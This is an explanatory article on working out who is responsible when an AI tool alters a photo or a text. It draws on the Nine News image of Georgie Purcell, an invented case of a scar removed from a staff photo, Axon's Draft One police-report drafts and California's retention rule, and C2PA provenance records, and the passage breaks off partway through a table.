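# Assigning responsibility for an AI-generated alteration when its maker cannot be identified

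## One altered picture and four possible makers

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, sound or text from patterns in existing ones. Ordinary editing programs now include it, so even cropping or enlarging a photograph can add details that no camera recorded. Such a change to the content of a picture, recording or text is an alteration. Before publication, a file usually passes through a series of people and systems, called its pipeline, and any of them may have made the alteration. When someone discovers an alteration and nobody admits to making it, somebody still has to decide who is responsible. They need to find out as much as the evidence allows about who made the change, then decide what to do if the evidence doesn't identify the maker.

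On 29 January 2024, Nine News, an Australian commercial television news service, illustrated a story on duck hunting with a picture of Georgie Purcell, an Animal Justice Party member of the Victorian state parliament. In the original photograph, which the Bendigo Advertiser newspaper had published, Purcell wears a white sleeveless dress. In Nine's version, she wore a halter top and skirt with her midriff bare. Purcell posted the two pictures side by side and wrote that Nine's version had also enlarged her breasts.

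Hugh Nailon, Nine's news director in Melbourne, apologised the next day. He said the graphics department had found the photograph online and resized it, and that "automation by Photoshop created an image that was not consistent with the original". Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that "any changes to this image would have required human intervention and approval." CBS News' *Australian TV news channel sparks outrage for editing photo of lawmaker* reported both statements and Purcell's remark that she accepted the apology but was "not convinced" by the reason.

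### What the two accounts imply

If Photoshop produced the new outfit unasked, nobody at Nine meant to make the politician's clothing more revealing. Nine's fault would then be carelessness, because someone saw the result, or should have checked it, and let it go to air. Adobe would also bear some responsibility for the way its product fills in a woman's body by default. If "human intervention" instead means that a person asked for a bare midriff, that person deliberately made a sexualised picture of an elected politician, and Adobe only supplied the tool.

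Adobe's sentence is consistent with both stories, though. Nine told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that it had used Generative Expand, a Photoshop feature that enlarges a picture by inventing what lies beyond its edge (*An AI-generated image of a Victorian MP raises wider questions*, 2024). In Adobe's tutorial for the feature, the user drags the border outwards, may leave the text prompt blank, clicks "Generate", and after a few seconds picks one of three variations or asks for three more. So "intervention and approval" can amount to clicking a button and then a thumbnail. Cam Wilson, writing for the news site Crikey, called Adobe's statement obviously true but pointed out that it refuted nothing Nine had claimed, since Nine never suggested that Photoshop had opened the file or broadcast it by itself. TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* (2024) interpreted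 the statement the same way.

Nine's account was not entirely consistent either. Nine at first said that no staff member was involved in altering the image, according to RNZ's *Nine apologises for using digitally altered image of Animal Justice Party MP* (2024). A Nine spokesman later told a regional news group that the picture was one of three AI-generated options, as the Wangaratta Chronicle's *Doctored image of Purcell chosen from three options* reported. If there were three options, someone at Nine chose the one with the bare midriff, or at least accepted it. Perhaps Nine meant only that nobody had intended the change.

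The tool could probably have done this unprompted. Nine said that it had started from a tighter crop of the photograph, which stopped above the waist, and dragged it downwards. T.J. Thomson, who lectures in digital media at RMIT University in Melbourne, wrote in *Nine was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress* (2024) that Photoshop simply extends the dress when the frame reaches Purcell's hips, but has to invent much more from a tighter frame, with variable results. When the ABC tried the feature on a photograph of a male employee, cut off just above the chin, it produced several torsos in different clothes.

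Wilson extended pictures of six politicians downwards on a fresh copy of Photoshop, with no text prompt, and looked only at the first three results for each. The men in suits got suits, and the men in T-shirts got jeans or other full-length trousers. For each of the three women, the tool produced more revealing clothing at least once; Jacinta Allan, the state premier, appeared in briefs. Wilson described the test as far from scientific, and it used a related feature, Generative Fill. Still, it is good evidence that Photoshop could make such a change without anyone asking for it, though no outside test can show whether it did so at Nine.

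Purcell's complaint about her breasts is harder to explain this way. Nine's account to the ABC concerned the midriff. According to the tutorial, Generative Expand preserves everything inside the original frame, and a Photoshop user made the same point in the comments under the Crikey article. However, *Generative Expand is Now Altering the Original Image* (Phillip24591310ew8e, 2025) complains that the feature had begun to distort the original area too. If the tool worked as described and the crop did not run through the chest, something else produced the effect. One candidate is a translucent grey square in Nine's graphic, which CBS News described as seeming to accentuate Purcell's chest. The changes to the midriff and chest may therefore have different origins.

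### Five questions that people run together

Nine and Adobe seemed to contradict each other because they were answering different questions. It helps to take five of these questions separately, including one about the hand-off of a file from one party to the next.

| Question | The Purcell picture | What the answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the published file differ in content from the original? | Yes. Anyone can compare it with the newspaper's photograph. | Whether a person made the difference by hand or an AI model generated it |
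| Did generative AI make the difference? | Nine said so, and nothing in Adobe's reply contradicts it. | Which of the many AI tools it was |
| Which model? | Adobe's Firefly, if Nine used the feature it named to the ABC. | Who was using it, and when |
| At which hand-off did the difference first appear? | Nine placed it in its own graphics department, so it first appeared when that department passed the picture on for broadcast. | Whether anyone there wanted it |
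| By whose decision, if anyone's, did it come about? | Somebody started the tool. Whether that person typed a prompt is not public. | Whether the decision deserves blame |

"The AI did it" answers the question about AI but can be mistaken for an answer to the question about decisions. Adobe's reply caused the opposite confusion. It was a very limited statement about decisions, but several news outlets took it as casting doubt on Nine's claim about the AI. Technical evidence can be misread in the same way. A test that correctly reports "AI-generated" doesn't show anything about the hand-off, and even correctly identifying the model doesn't show who was using it, because thousands of people may have the same program.

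The answers need not come in the table's order. Sometimes one admission supplies most of them, as when a journalist acknowledged having "sharpened" a photograph of a campaign event with ChatGPT (The A.V. Club, *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*). The answer to the question about decisions can also be that nobody decided on the alteration. This happens with an unrequested change, which a tool makes without its user asking for it, even though a person decided to use the tool.

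### Cause, blame, compensation and correction

"Who is responsible?" has several meanings, and the Purcell case shows them coming apart.

Who or what caused the change is a factual question about what happened to the file. The cause can be software or a person who meant no harm. Wilson compared Photoshop to a broken machine on a production line, where the machine introduced the flaw but Nine was still at fault for the finished product.

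Causing an alteration is not enough to make someone to blame for it. Roughly, a person is to blame if they did something wrong and could have been expected to do better. That can include people who never touched the part of the picture that changed. Meredith Broussard, who researches data journalism at New York University, told the ABC that whoever was operating the program should have spotted the changes and not used the picture. Thomson (2024), in a statement for RMIT, doubted that the process had been fully automated and added that it would make little difference, since publishing AI output without human oversight goes against the Australian journalists' code of ethics. Purcell said Nine's staff would have noticed if the AI had produced Allan in a crop top. Her accusation is that people at Nine failed to notice the changes, so it stands even if Photoshop made all of them.

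Whether someone owes compensation is a legal question with its own rules about who pays. Thomson noted that a person in Purcell's position might have a defamation case if the altered image caused, or could cause, "serious harm", depending on the jurisdiction. Purcell reported sexist abuse online afterwards. Defamation concerns publication, so a claim would most likely reach Nine whichever account of the editing is true. Conversely, someone can be plainly to blame for a picture that did no harm a court would recognise.

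Another duty is to explain the change and correct it. Nine could apologise without knowing who had made the change, because it had broadcast the picture, and it did so within a day, well before anyone outside had worked out what the software could do. Explaining the cause may not be enough. In *Why I'm not done fighting*, Purcell (2024) accepted the apology but objected that Nine's explanation left out consent. Nine later set out who carries this duty. Its principles, reported in *'We start and end with humans'* (Baumann, 2024), state that its people take responsibility for the content they produce, and guidelines from Nine Publishing (2025), the group's newspaper arm, require a human between any AI tool and the audience.

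### Two kinds of gap

Sometimes an inquiry ends without a name. There are two quite different reasons why that can happen.

An evidential gap exists when someone is responsible but nobody can show who. A responsibility gap exists when harm occurred and no one meets the conditions for being responsible for it. To tell them apart, imagine a perfect record of every click, prompt and saved version, together with what each person knew at the time. If that record would identify someone who is to blame, the gap is evidential. If the record were complete and still pointed to nobody, because the tool acted unasked and everyone involved had taken reasonable care, it is a responsibility gap. (Philosophers disagree about how often the second situation really arises.)

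The Purcell case left the public with at most a gap in evidence, and probably one that would be easy to close. Whoever resized the picture knows whether they typed a prompt. According to the Adobe tutorial, Photoshop also puts generated material on its own layer, so if Nine kept the working file, it would show which parts of the body the software generated.

Mistaking either gap for the other does harm. If a company treats an evidential gap as a responsibility gap, it concludes that the AI did it and no one is to blame, and it stops looking while the logs still exist. If an employee did ask for the change, that employee gets away with it, and others learn that the excuse works. If the company instead treats a responsibility gap as an evidential gap, it keeps looking for a culprit, and suspicion is likely to settle on whoever kept the worst records or is easiest to drop. Freelancers often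 fit both descriptions. Better records can close an evidential gap, but in a responsibility gap someone will have to answer for the outcome only if a rule or agreement assigns that duty, preferably in advance.

A gap can also affect only one kind of responsibility. For example, someone may have to correct a change even if nobody is to blame for it.

### The staff photograph

Purcell's picture stayed inside one company between the download and the broadcast, so Nine was responsible for it no matter which employee did what. Files often pass between companies, as they do in the following invented case, where the businesses have good reason to blame each other.

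A client company sends a staff photograph to a freelance editor, who retouches it in software with generative features and returns it. The client crops the picture and posts it on an online platform, which processes all uploads automatically. One employee has a facial scar that is visible in the file the client sent but missing from the published picture. The editor, the client and the platform all deny removing it.

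A possible maker is a person, company or system that had the file and the means to make the alteration. Here there are four hypotheses about who or what that was:

- The editor asked the software to remove the scar.
- The editor's software removed it unrequested, while the editor was using it for something else.
- The client removed it after the picture came back, while cropping it or in some other edit.
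- The platform's automatic processing removed it after the upload.

The denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone involved may be telling the truth if the editor's software or the platform's processing removed the scar. Establishing that AI was involved would not narrow the possibilities much either, since generative software may have run at any of the three stages. It may also have run at none of them, because an editor can paint out a scar by hand and a small scar can blur away when a platform shrinks a picture.

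Blame depends on who made the change. An editor who asked for the removal deliberately altered someone's face, although the client shares the blame if its instructions invited that sort of tidying. An editor whose software made the change unrequested is at fault only for failing to notice it, and if the change was too slight to notice and nobody had reason to expect it, there may be a true responsibility gap. The software developer's responsibility also needs considering here, because it chose how the feature behaves. If the client made the change, the editor is not to blame, and which employee did it is an internal question, as it was at Nine. If the platform made it, the client approved a picture that still had the scar and had no chance to see the difference until the public could.

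The client's duty to the employee is the same under all four hypotheses. The client published the picture, and it can replace it today and explain that the cause is still unknown. Who is to blame for the removal, and who should pay for any harm, depends on which hypothesis is true.

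## Listing the possible makers and securing the records

In the invented case, the editor, the editor's software, the client's own staff or the platform could have removed the scar. The investigator should check that this list is complete before trying to shorten it, and for that they need to know how each candidate could have changed the picture. Collecting the files and logs needed to distinguish between the candidates is more urgent, because some of these records disappear when a browser tab is closed.

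### How software changes what nobody asked it to change

Generative editing tools mostly work in one of two ways, and the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to explain an unrequested change.

Some tools generate new content for an area the user selects, using the surroundings as a guide. The new content can be badly wrong, as the Nine News picture shows, but everything outside the selected area should stay the same. That is why the change to Purcell's chest was harder to explain than her bare midriff.

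Instruction-based editors leave no boundary between edited and unedited areas, because they typically regenerate the whole picture. When the user types a request such as "make this sharper", the program first converts the original into a compact set of numbers, which keeps the layout and general appearance but loses some fine detail. It then generates a new picture to fit both the numbers and the request. Even the parts that look untouched are re-created, and where detail was lost, the model fills in something typical of the pictures it learned from. Most cheeks in those pictures have no scar, so a request to sharpen or brighten a portrait can remove one even if the user never mentioned the face. *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (Smith, 2026) describes an edit that added the dog but also changed a face.

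An investigator can't always tell from the name on the button which method a program uses, because some products regenerate the whole picture and then paste only part of it back. To find out, the investigator can run the tool on another finely detailed photograph and check whether the areas that should have stayed the same have changed.

Even sharpening or enlarging an image requires software to invent detail. Many different faces would look identical once blurred, and a sharpening tool outputs just one of them. In Puloka, a criminal case in King County, Washington, the defence offered video that it had enhanced with AI. *Digital Parallel Construction*, published by Criminal Legal News, reports that the court found the tool had added about sixteen times the number of pixels in the source footage and had "created false image detail", and excluded the video. At that ratio, only about 6 per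 cent of the pixels could have come straight from the camera.

Se og Hør, a Norwegian celebrity magazine, made the same mistake in public. On 1 June 2026 it published a picture of Marius Borg Høiby, the son of Norway's crown princess, in an inflatable pool in Oslo prison with two other inmates. The magazine took the story down within minutes, after somebody noticed that Høiby had six fingers and that his tattoos were in the wrong places. According to Digi.no's *Se og Hør forbyr KI-redigering etter Høiby-tabben*, editor-in-chief Niklas Kokkinn-Thoresen said that the newsroom had tried to make the grainy original clearer, and that somebody had used an AI tool to do it. He said that he had not known this until the picture was already out, and that the magazine should probably have published the original.

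The newsroom wanted a clearer picture, but the tool also changed the anatomy. Changes to both the hand and the tattoos suggest that it regenerated much of the picture, though the magazine didn't name the tool. The case was easy to solve because the file was in one newsroom, the editor admitted what had happened, and anyone could see that the number of fingers was wrong. An editor who has never met the employee would find a missing scar much harder to notice.

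Kokkinn-Thoresen's new rule allows staff to use only Photoshop and the usual tools, and bans AI tools on pictures. But Photoshop has AI features of its own, which a user can apply by mistake, as Nine News discovered. Such a rule has to name specific features, and an investigator should ask which feature someone used, because "I only used Photoshop" can be true of a picture that is largely generated.

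Text can be altered in a similar way, since a chatbot asked to correct an article's spelling usually outputs the whole article again and may change any sentence. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reported that the New York Times had printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. An AI system can also add a plausible inference. *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI-written police reports, cites a healthcare worker's testimony that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

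### Changes that an editor or a client asks for

The same software will also remove a scar on request. In October 2026, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied in the first test, leaving the clothing and hair unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini also refused on a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok complied again, according to Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026).

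The tools were asked to make these changes, so the tests are no evidence that they erase scars unasked. The tests do show that a one-line prompt can remove a scar and leave everything else intact, with no retouching skill needed. They also show that a single refusal proves little. If the editor in the invented case says "my software won't do that" and demonstrates a refusal, the software might still make the edit on another photograph.

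The wording of a prompt can also make it hard to tell whether the user requested a change. The BBC's prompt didn't mention scars, but "normal" clearly implies removing them when the person in the picture has one. "Make her look professional" is less clear, and "improve this photo" is less clear still. The answer sometimes depends on what the user could reasonably have expected the words to do, so an investigator needs the exact prompt, not the editor's summary of it.

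A deliberate edit of this sort can come to light when the person in the picture sees it. The television presenter Katie Piper, who had hundreds of operations after an acid attack in 2008, publicly criticised what AI presents as a normal face after someone uploaded her photograph to Grok and asked it to "fix her face".

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, also discovered a change by looking at a photograph of herself, in a case close to the invented one. She has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister. In the photograph, which a workplace newsletter printed, her skin was smooth, and the redness and hard skin on her hands were gone. Tech Times UK reported that somebody had apparently used AI to rearrange the images, not to change anyone's appearance. Canva, the online design service, said it "does not automatically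 retouch photos" and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed the cause.

Here the suspected step comes during layout, when everybody may think of the picture as finished. The client in the invented case also cropped the photograph during layout, and it should ask its staff what program they used before it writes to the editor. Canva's statement describes how the product behaves in general, and an investigator should treat it as they would Adobe's reply to Nine. It makes an unrequested change by Canva less likely, but it doesn't cover other software that may have touched the photograph. An investigator would learn much more from the newsletter's design file and the photograph as someone first placed it there.

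### What a platform does after the upload

In 2025 YouTube used AI-powered tools to "unblur, denoise and improve clarity" in some uploaded Shorts, its brief vertical videos. Koskie (2025) pointed out in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* that neither the creators nor the viewers knew. YouTube confirmed the processing after people including the musicians Rick Beato and Rhett Shull noticed that their faces looked odd. It described the method as traditional machine learning, not generative AI. By that account the result would fall outside the strict definition of an AI-generated alteration, but someone whose face looks different still needs to know who changed it.

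Koskie thought that YouTube was probably within its legal rights, and gave older examples of unrequested alterations. In 2021 some Android users of TikTok found that the app had applied a beauty filter to their posts without asking. In 2018 the Smart HDR feature on new iPhones smoothed people's skin, an effect Apple later called a bug and reversed. Complaints have continued. Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people*, reported that users of all three services objected to photos generated or edited without their consent.

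The iPhone example adds an easily forgotten candidate, the camera. In the invented case the camera is ruled out, because the scar is visible in the file the client sent to the editor. If the earliest surviving copy already has the flaw, the camera or phone belongs on the list, along with anyone who handled the file before that copy existed.

Platform processing is hard to investigate afterwards. Uploading the video again is a useful test, but it can mislead. YouTube processed only some videos, and a platform can change its settings at any time, so a second upload that keeps the scar doesn't rule out the platform as the source of the change.

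### Bracketing the change between two copies

The quickest way to shorten the list is to find the last copy that still has the scar and the first copy that lacks it. The change happened between those two, so the possible makers are whoever and whatever handled the file in the meantime. The work goes like this:

1. Write down the file's route, including stops that nobody thinks of as editing, such as a messaging app that shrinks attachments or a website that makes its own thumbnails. Note who opened the file at each stop and with which program.
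2. From each party, get the earliest copy it had (the file as it arrived) and the latest (the file as it left). Ask for the files themselves, because a screenshot or a fresh export is a new picture.
3. Calculate a hash of each file, which is a short code that a free program derives from the file's contents. If the sender's copy and the recipient's copy have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes the same file, and nothing changed on the way. If the hashes differ, examine the transfer itself.
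4. Put the copies in order and compare the same patch of the picture in each, at the same size.
5. When two neighbouring copies bracket the change, look for saved versions between them and repeat the comparison.

For the staff photograph, the possible outcomes are these:

| Last copy with the scar | First copy without it | Who or what remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File the client sent | File the editor returned | The editor or the editor's software |
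| File the editor returned | File the client uploaded | The client, including the software it cropped with |
| File the client uploaded | Published picture | The platform |
| File the client sent (nobody kept the returned file) | File the client uploaded | The editor, the editor's software or the client |

The first file to get is the one the editor returned. It rules out the editor and the editor's software if it shows the scar, and the client and the platform if it doesn't. As the last row of the table shows, without that file three of the four hypotheses remain possible, even when every other copy is available.

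The method assumes that each copy was made from the one before it, which isn't always true. For example, the client's web team may have been unable to find the retouched photograph and cropped the original again. The editor's work would then be irrelevant to the published picture, whatever the returned file looks like. An investigator can check whether another of the editor's changes, such as a cleaned-up background, appears in the published version.

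A change can also happen in two stages. If the editor's software softens the scar and the platform's compression removes what is left, no single pair of copies contains the whole change. An investigator should describe what each copy shows, and not sort them into "clean" and "altered" when one is halfway between.

Someone could also produce a false copy afterwards. An editor who removed the scar still has the original and could export a new "returned file" that shows the scar. Both sides' copies therefore matter. The client's mailbox should hold the file the editor sent, and if its hash matches that of the editor's copy, neither of them can have swapped the file without the other's help. A single copy from an interested party is much weaker evidence.

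Even a perfect bracket identifies only the hand-off, so the client needs records of what happened inside the editor's software to learn whether the editor asked for the change.

### Which records to ask for, and how soon they go

| Record | What it can settle | Who holds it | How it disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and chat histories | Whether anyone asked for the change | The user's account, and often the provider | The user deletes them or the provider's retention period ends; some tools never store them |
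| Working file, with its layers and saved versions | Which step made the change | The editor, or the editor's cloud storage | Someone flattens or overwrites the file; Photoshop clears its list of undo steps when the document closes |
| The provider's logs | Whether an account used a generative feature, and when | The company that runs the tool | On the company's own schedule |
| The original upload | Whether the platform received a picture with the scar | The uploader, and perhaps the platform | The uploader tidies up; the platform may keep only its processed version |
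| Emails and messages | What each party sent, and with what instructions | Both parties | Automatic deletion in mail and chat programs |

Prompts are the most direct evidence of decisions, but they are often the easiest records to lose. An empty prompt history is weak evidence that the editor didn't make the alteration, because the editor may have used another account or a feature that doesn't need a prompt. The working file, when it exists, is usually more informative and harder to lose by accident. Emails help establish blame as well as cause, since they show what the client's instructions encouraged.

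A written request to preserve records should go to every party on the day someone discovers the alteration. It should name the file, the dates and the accounts, and ask the recipient to stop any automatic deletion. Sending everyone the same letter avoids accusing anyone. A freelance editor who feels accused has a reason to get rid of the working file, so the letter should instead give them a reason to look for it by saying that the records may clear them.

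Retention periods vary too much between tools and contracts for a general figure to be useful. The provider's current documentation gives the period that applies.

### Draft One, which kept no drafts

In one well-documented case, a vendor of police-report software chose not to keep the record that would have settled who wrote what. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, introduced Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a report, with bracketed gaps where information is missing. The officer corrects the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's records system.

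A false statement in the finished report may thus come from the transcription, the language model or the officer. The software does produce some. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* reports that the King County prosecutors' office in Seattle noted in a September 2024 memo that a Draft One report had placed an officer at a scene where that officer had not been. In Heber City, Utah, an AI report said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes the incident without naming the tool. Anyone would notice the error about the frog, but a false statement that an officer was at the scene could easily reach a courtroom.

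In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft was lost. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager was asked whether anyone could tell afterwards which parts the AI had written. He replied that the company didn't store the original draft, "and that's by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices.

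In the terms used for the staff photograph, the AI draft is the copy at the hand-off between the software and the officer. Without it, the record goes straight from the audio to the signed report, and either the software or the officer could have made a change in between. EFF gave the example of a report that mentions a "threatening gesture". Draft One doesn't process the video, so the phrase must come from something said aloud, a guess by the model, or the officer's own addition. The audio can rule out the first explanation, but only the draft can distinguish between the other two.

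EFF worried mostly about officers who lie. If an officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can answer "the AI wrote that", and Draft One's design makes this hard to disprove. The excuse is believable because the software does make mistakes. Techdirt noted that officers in Lafayette, Indiana, who tested Axon's simpler Form One complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage. The missing draft also hurts honest officers, because one who overlooked a false detail generated by the model can't show that they didn't make it up.

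#### Axon's defence

An Axon director who works with the justice system defended the design by arguing that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report. *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) includes a similar defence from the company, which said that Draft One copies the existing process, in which only the final, approved report is saved and open to disclosure, and that officers "remain fully responsible for the content". Axon added that an unalterable audit trail records every use of the software, that reports carry a disclaimer by default, and that agencies could now export figures on how many drafts each user had generated. In a separate response to a human-rights organisation, Axon wrote that its safeguards make the use of Draft One visible "at every stage".

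The comparison with a word processor fails for attribution. When one person writes a report, every draft has the same author, so discarding the drafts doesn't obscure who wrote what. EFF made the same objection, arguing that Draft One combines the work of two parties and should perhaps produce two records. The audit trail is a better argument because it can show whether AI was involved, which is one of the questions in the Purcell case, but it can't show who wrote a particular sentence. Axon's point about responsibility is serious, though. If the officer who signs must answer for the whole report, a court can hold that officer responsible without knowing who wrote which line, much as Nine had to answer for its broadcast. But the court still wouldn't know whether the officer lied or was careless, and those call for very different consequences.

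Axon's audit trail was also less useful in practice than it sounded. Police in Lafayette told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it put a disclosure in each report and could search for it. According to Policing Insight, chiefs whose officers pasted Draft One's text into ordinary reports didn't know which ones the AI had drafted.

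Axon sometimes had more information than its customers. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request for such reports, a company representative first explained that no filter existed, then wrote that Axon tracked the reports internally and had exported the data. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) described a programme in which a language model compares the AI draft with the submitted report and summarises the officer's edits, to improve the product. Axon could keep the summaries for up to seven years, unless an agency asked for earlier deletion. The summaries would be of little help in a dispute over a particular sentence, because the process strips out names and other identifying details. An investigator should still ask the vendor directly what it holds rather than rely on what the customer can see on screen.

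### California's rule and what Axon keeps now

California changed this with Senate Bill 524. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and two police associations were among its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, argued that products already had features such as audit trails and AI disclosures. Not all of them kept the first draft, however. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments could not comply using Draft One as it was then designed. Axon would have to change the product, or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

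Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, a police agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report. Each AI-assisted report must name the program, include a notice that AI wrote it fully or in part, and be signed by an officer who has verified the facts. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which seems right because the officer hasn't yet approved it. Utah's law is weaker. EFF described it as requiring a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer has checked the report, neither of which shows who wrote a given sentence.

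Anyone with California's two texts can compare them and see what changed after the software finished. The public generally can't get them, because the state exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF noted. In a particular case, access will mostly be limited to courts, prosecutors, defence lawyers and auditors.

Axon responded with a feature, planned for December 2025, that retains original drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, the feature saves the AI's text as the officer first saw it, and an administrator can download that text as a plain text file. It doesn't save the versions between that draft and the final report. If a supervisor also changed the report, the saved draft won't help to separate the supervisor's changes from the officer's.

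The feature is off by default because, Axon says, it didn't want to store drafts automatically before agencies had updated their policies. Unless an administrator has switched it on, drafts are handled much as EFF found in 2025. In Axon Evidence, the company's system for storing recordings, the working text exists only in the browser tab and is lost when the tab is closed. In Axon Records, its report system, the narrative saves to the cloud once the officer inserts it, but the original AI version isn't kept separately. Axon's sales material has advertised a log of each use "without storing the draft itself".

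The log doesn't depend on that setting. For each request it records the user's name and IP address, the recordings used, the type of incident, the level of charges and whether there was an arrest. It also records the signature and the full wording that the officer signed. A missing signature doesn't prove that nobody used the AI text, because officers can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the program asks them to sign. The log would still contain the original request.

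Drafts can be lost even when retention is switched on. An agency can choose to have drafts deleted along with the recordings they came from, and body-camera footage may well be kept for less time than the report. Axon warns agencies not to use this option if they must keep reports longer than evidence, and a Californian department that ignored the warning could break the law through automatic deletion. In Axon Records, partially sealing a report so that its narrative is redacted deletes the whole original draft, unless somebody has downloaded it first.

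The missing record of the officer's own input is a bigger gap. Before Draft One writes the narrative, an officer can type or dictate additional details for it to include. The system logs that the officer supplied notes but doesn't store the notes themselves. Suppose an officer dictates "he made a threatening gesture", which nobody says on the recording. The sentence would appear in the retained first draft, and someone comparing that draft with the final report would attribute it to the AI. An investigator should therefore check the log for officer notes before concluding that the model invented something. If the log shows none and the audio contains nothing of the kind, the model is by far the most likely source.

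Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) reported from Michigan that police departments were still considering whether to adopt Draft One in October 2026. For any report written with it, the date matters as much as the state, because turning retention on today can't recover a draft from last month. The agency's audit trail records changes to the retention setting, so an investigator can see when someone turned it on and whether anyone has since turned it off.

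## Reading the file's signed history

Most of the records described so far are controlled by someone with a stake in the outcome. The editor keeps the working file, the platform keeps its logs, and Axon decides what its audit trail contains. Some cameras and programs also write a history into the file itself, which stays with the file each time it is passed on. A file's provenance is the recorded history of where it came from and what happened to it.

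The main open standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that had more than 500 members when it published *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). If every party in the invented case had used software that follows the standard, the client would probably know within minutes which program changed the employee's face. The client might still not know whether anyone had asked for the change, because the standard does not require software to record prompts.

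### What one signed record contains

C2PA calls each signed record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the public. According to the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature.

An assertion is a statement about the file, such as a list of edits, the camera details or a thumbnail of the picture. The claim lists all the assertions and gives a hash for each, the same kind of short code an investigator would use to compare two copies. The program that writes the manifest signs the claim with a private key and includes a certificate, a digital document in which an authority confirms whose key it is. The holder of that certificate is the signer.

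An ordinary manifest must contain two assertions, a list of edits and a hard binding. The hard binding is a hash of the file's contents that ties the manifest to that exact file. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash excludes the manifest's own bytes.

A program that checks the file does roughly this:

1. It uses the certificate to test the signature against the claim. The test fails if anyone has changed the claim since the signing.
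2. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares the result with the claim. A mismatch means that someone has changed that assertion.
3. It recalculates the hash of the file. A mismatch means that the picture has changed since the signing, or that the manifest belongs to a different picture.
4. It looks up whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority that it accepts.

The hash in the third step is strict. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores C2PA and the manifest happens to survive, the hash no longer matches. The mismatch shows that the file changed after the last signature, but not what changed or who changed it.

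C2PA deliberately limits its check to whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. Its guiding principles rule out judging whether a history is "good" or "bad". A manifest can therefore be valid even if the program that wrote it recorded the edits inaccurately, because the signature protects an inaccurate list just as well.

### How the records form a chain

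When a program makes a new file from one that already has a manifest, C2PA calls the older file an ingredient of the new one. The program copies the ingredient's manifests into the new file, adds an assertion that points to them, and writes its own manifest last. The assertion also records whether the ingredient is a parent, which the program opened and changed, or a component, such as a picture that someone pasted in.

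The chain can start in the camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes cameras that sign a still photograph at the moment of capture. (Apple has gone its own way, with an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs pictures under an Apple scheme outside C2PA, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported.)

Only the last manifest can be tested against the picture, because the earlier versions are no longer in the file. C2PA therefore requires a program to validate an ingredient when importing it, and the new manifest stores the result. If someone has kept an earlier copy whose manifest matches the one stored in the chain, and whose contents match that manifest's hash, that copy is the file the next program opened. The client and the editor could use this check to settle an argument about which file the editor returned.

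The links also let a reader check whether each copy came from the one before it. If the client's web team had cropped the original photograph instead of the retouched one, the cropping program's manifest would link directly to the camera's, and the editor's session wouldn't appear in the chain.

Dates help expose a copy made afterwards. Section 10 of the specification encourages programs to get a time-stamp from an independent authority, which proves that the signature existed by a given time. An editor who exported a new "returned file" with the scar a month later would get a time-stamp from the wrong month. Time-stamps are optional, though, and a manifest may contain only the time the program itself reported, which is weaker evidence because it can depend on a computer's clock.

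A later program can remove some assertions from earlier manifests, for example to hide where a photograph was taken. C2PA calls this redaction. The program must list the removed assertions in its own claim, and their labels show what type of information each one held. It must never remove the list of edits or the hard binding. Thumbnails and prompts don't have that protection, so an investigator may find a note that a prompt once existed and have to ask an earlier holder for their copy of the file.

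### What was done, and whether a model did it

The list of edits is the most useful assertion for explaining an alteration. C2PA calls the entries in this list actions. The first action must be either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for an existing one. Later actions have names such as "edited", "placed" or "enhanced", and each can include a time, the name of the software and a description.

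An action can also have a digital source type, a code that shows what sort of process produced the content. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for software makers, lists these codes, which come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry:

| Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
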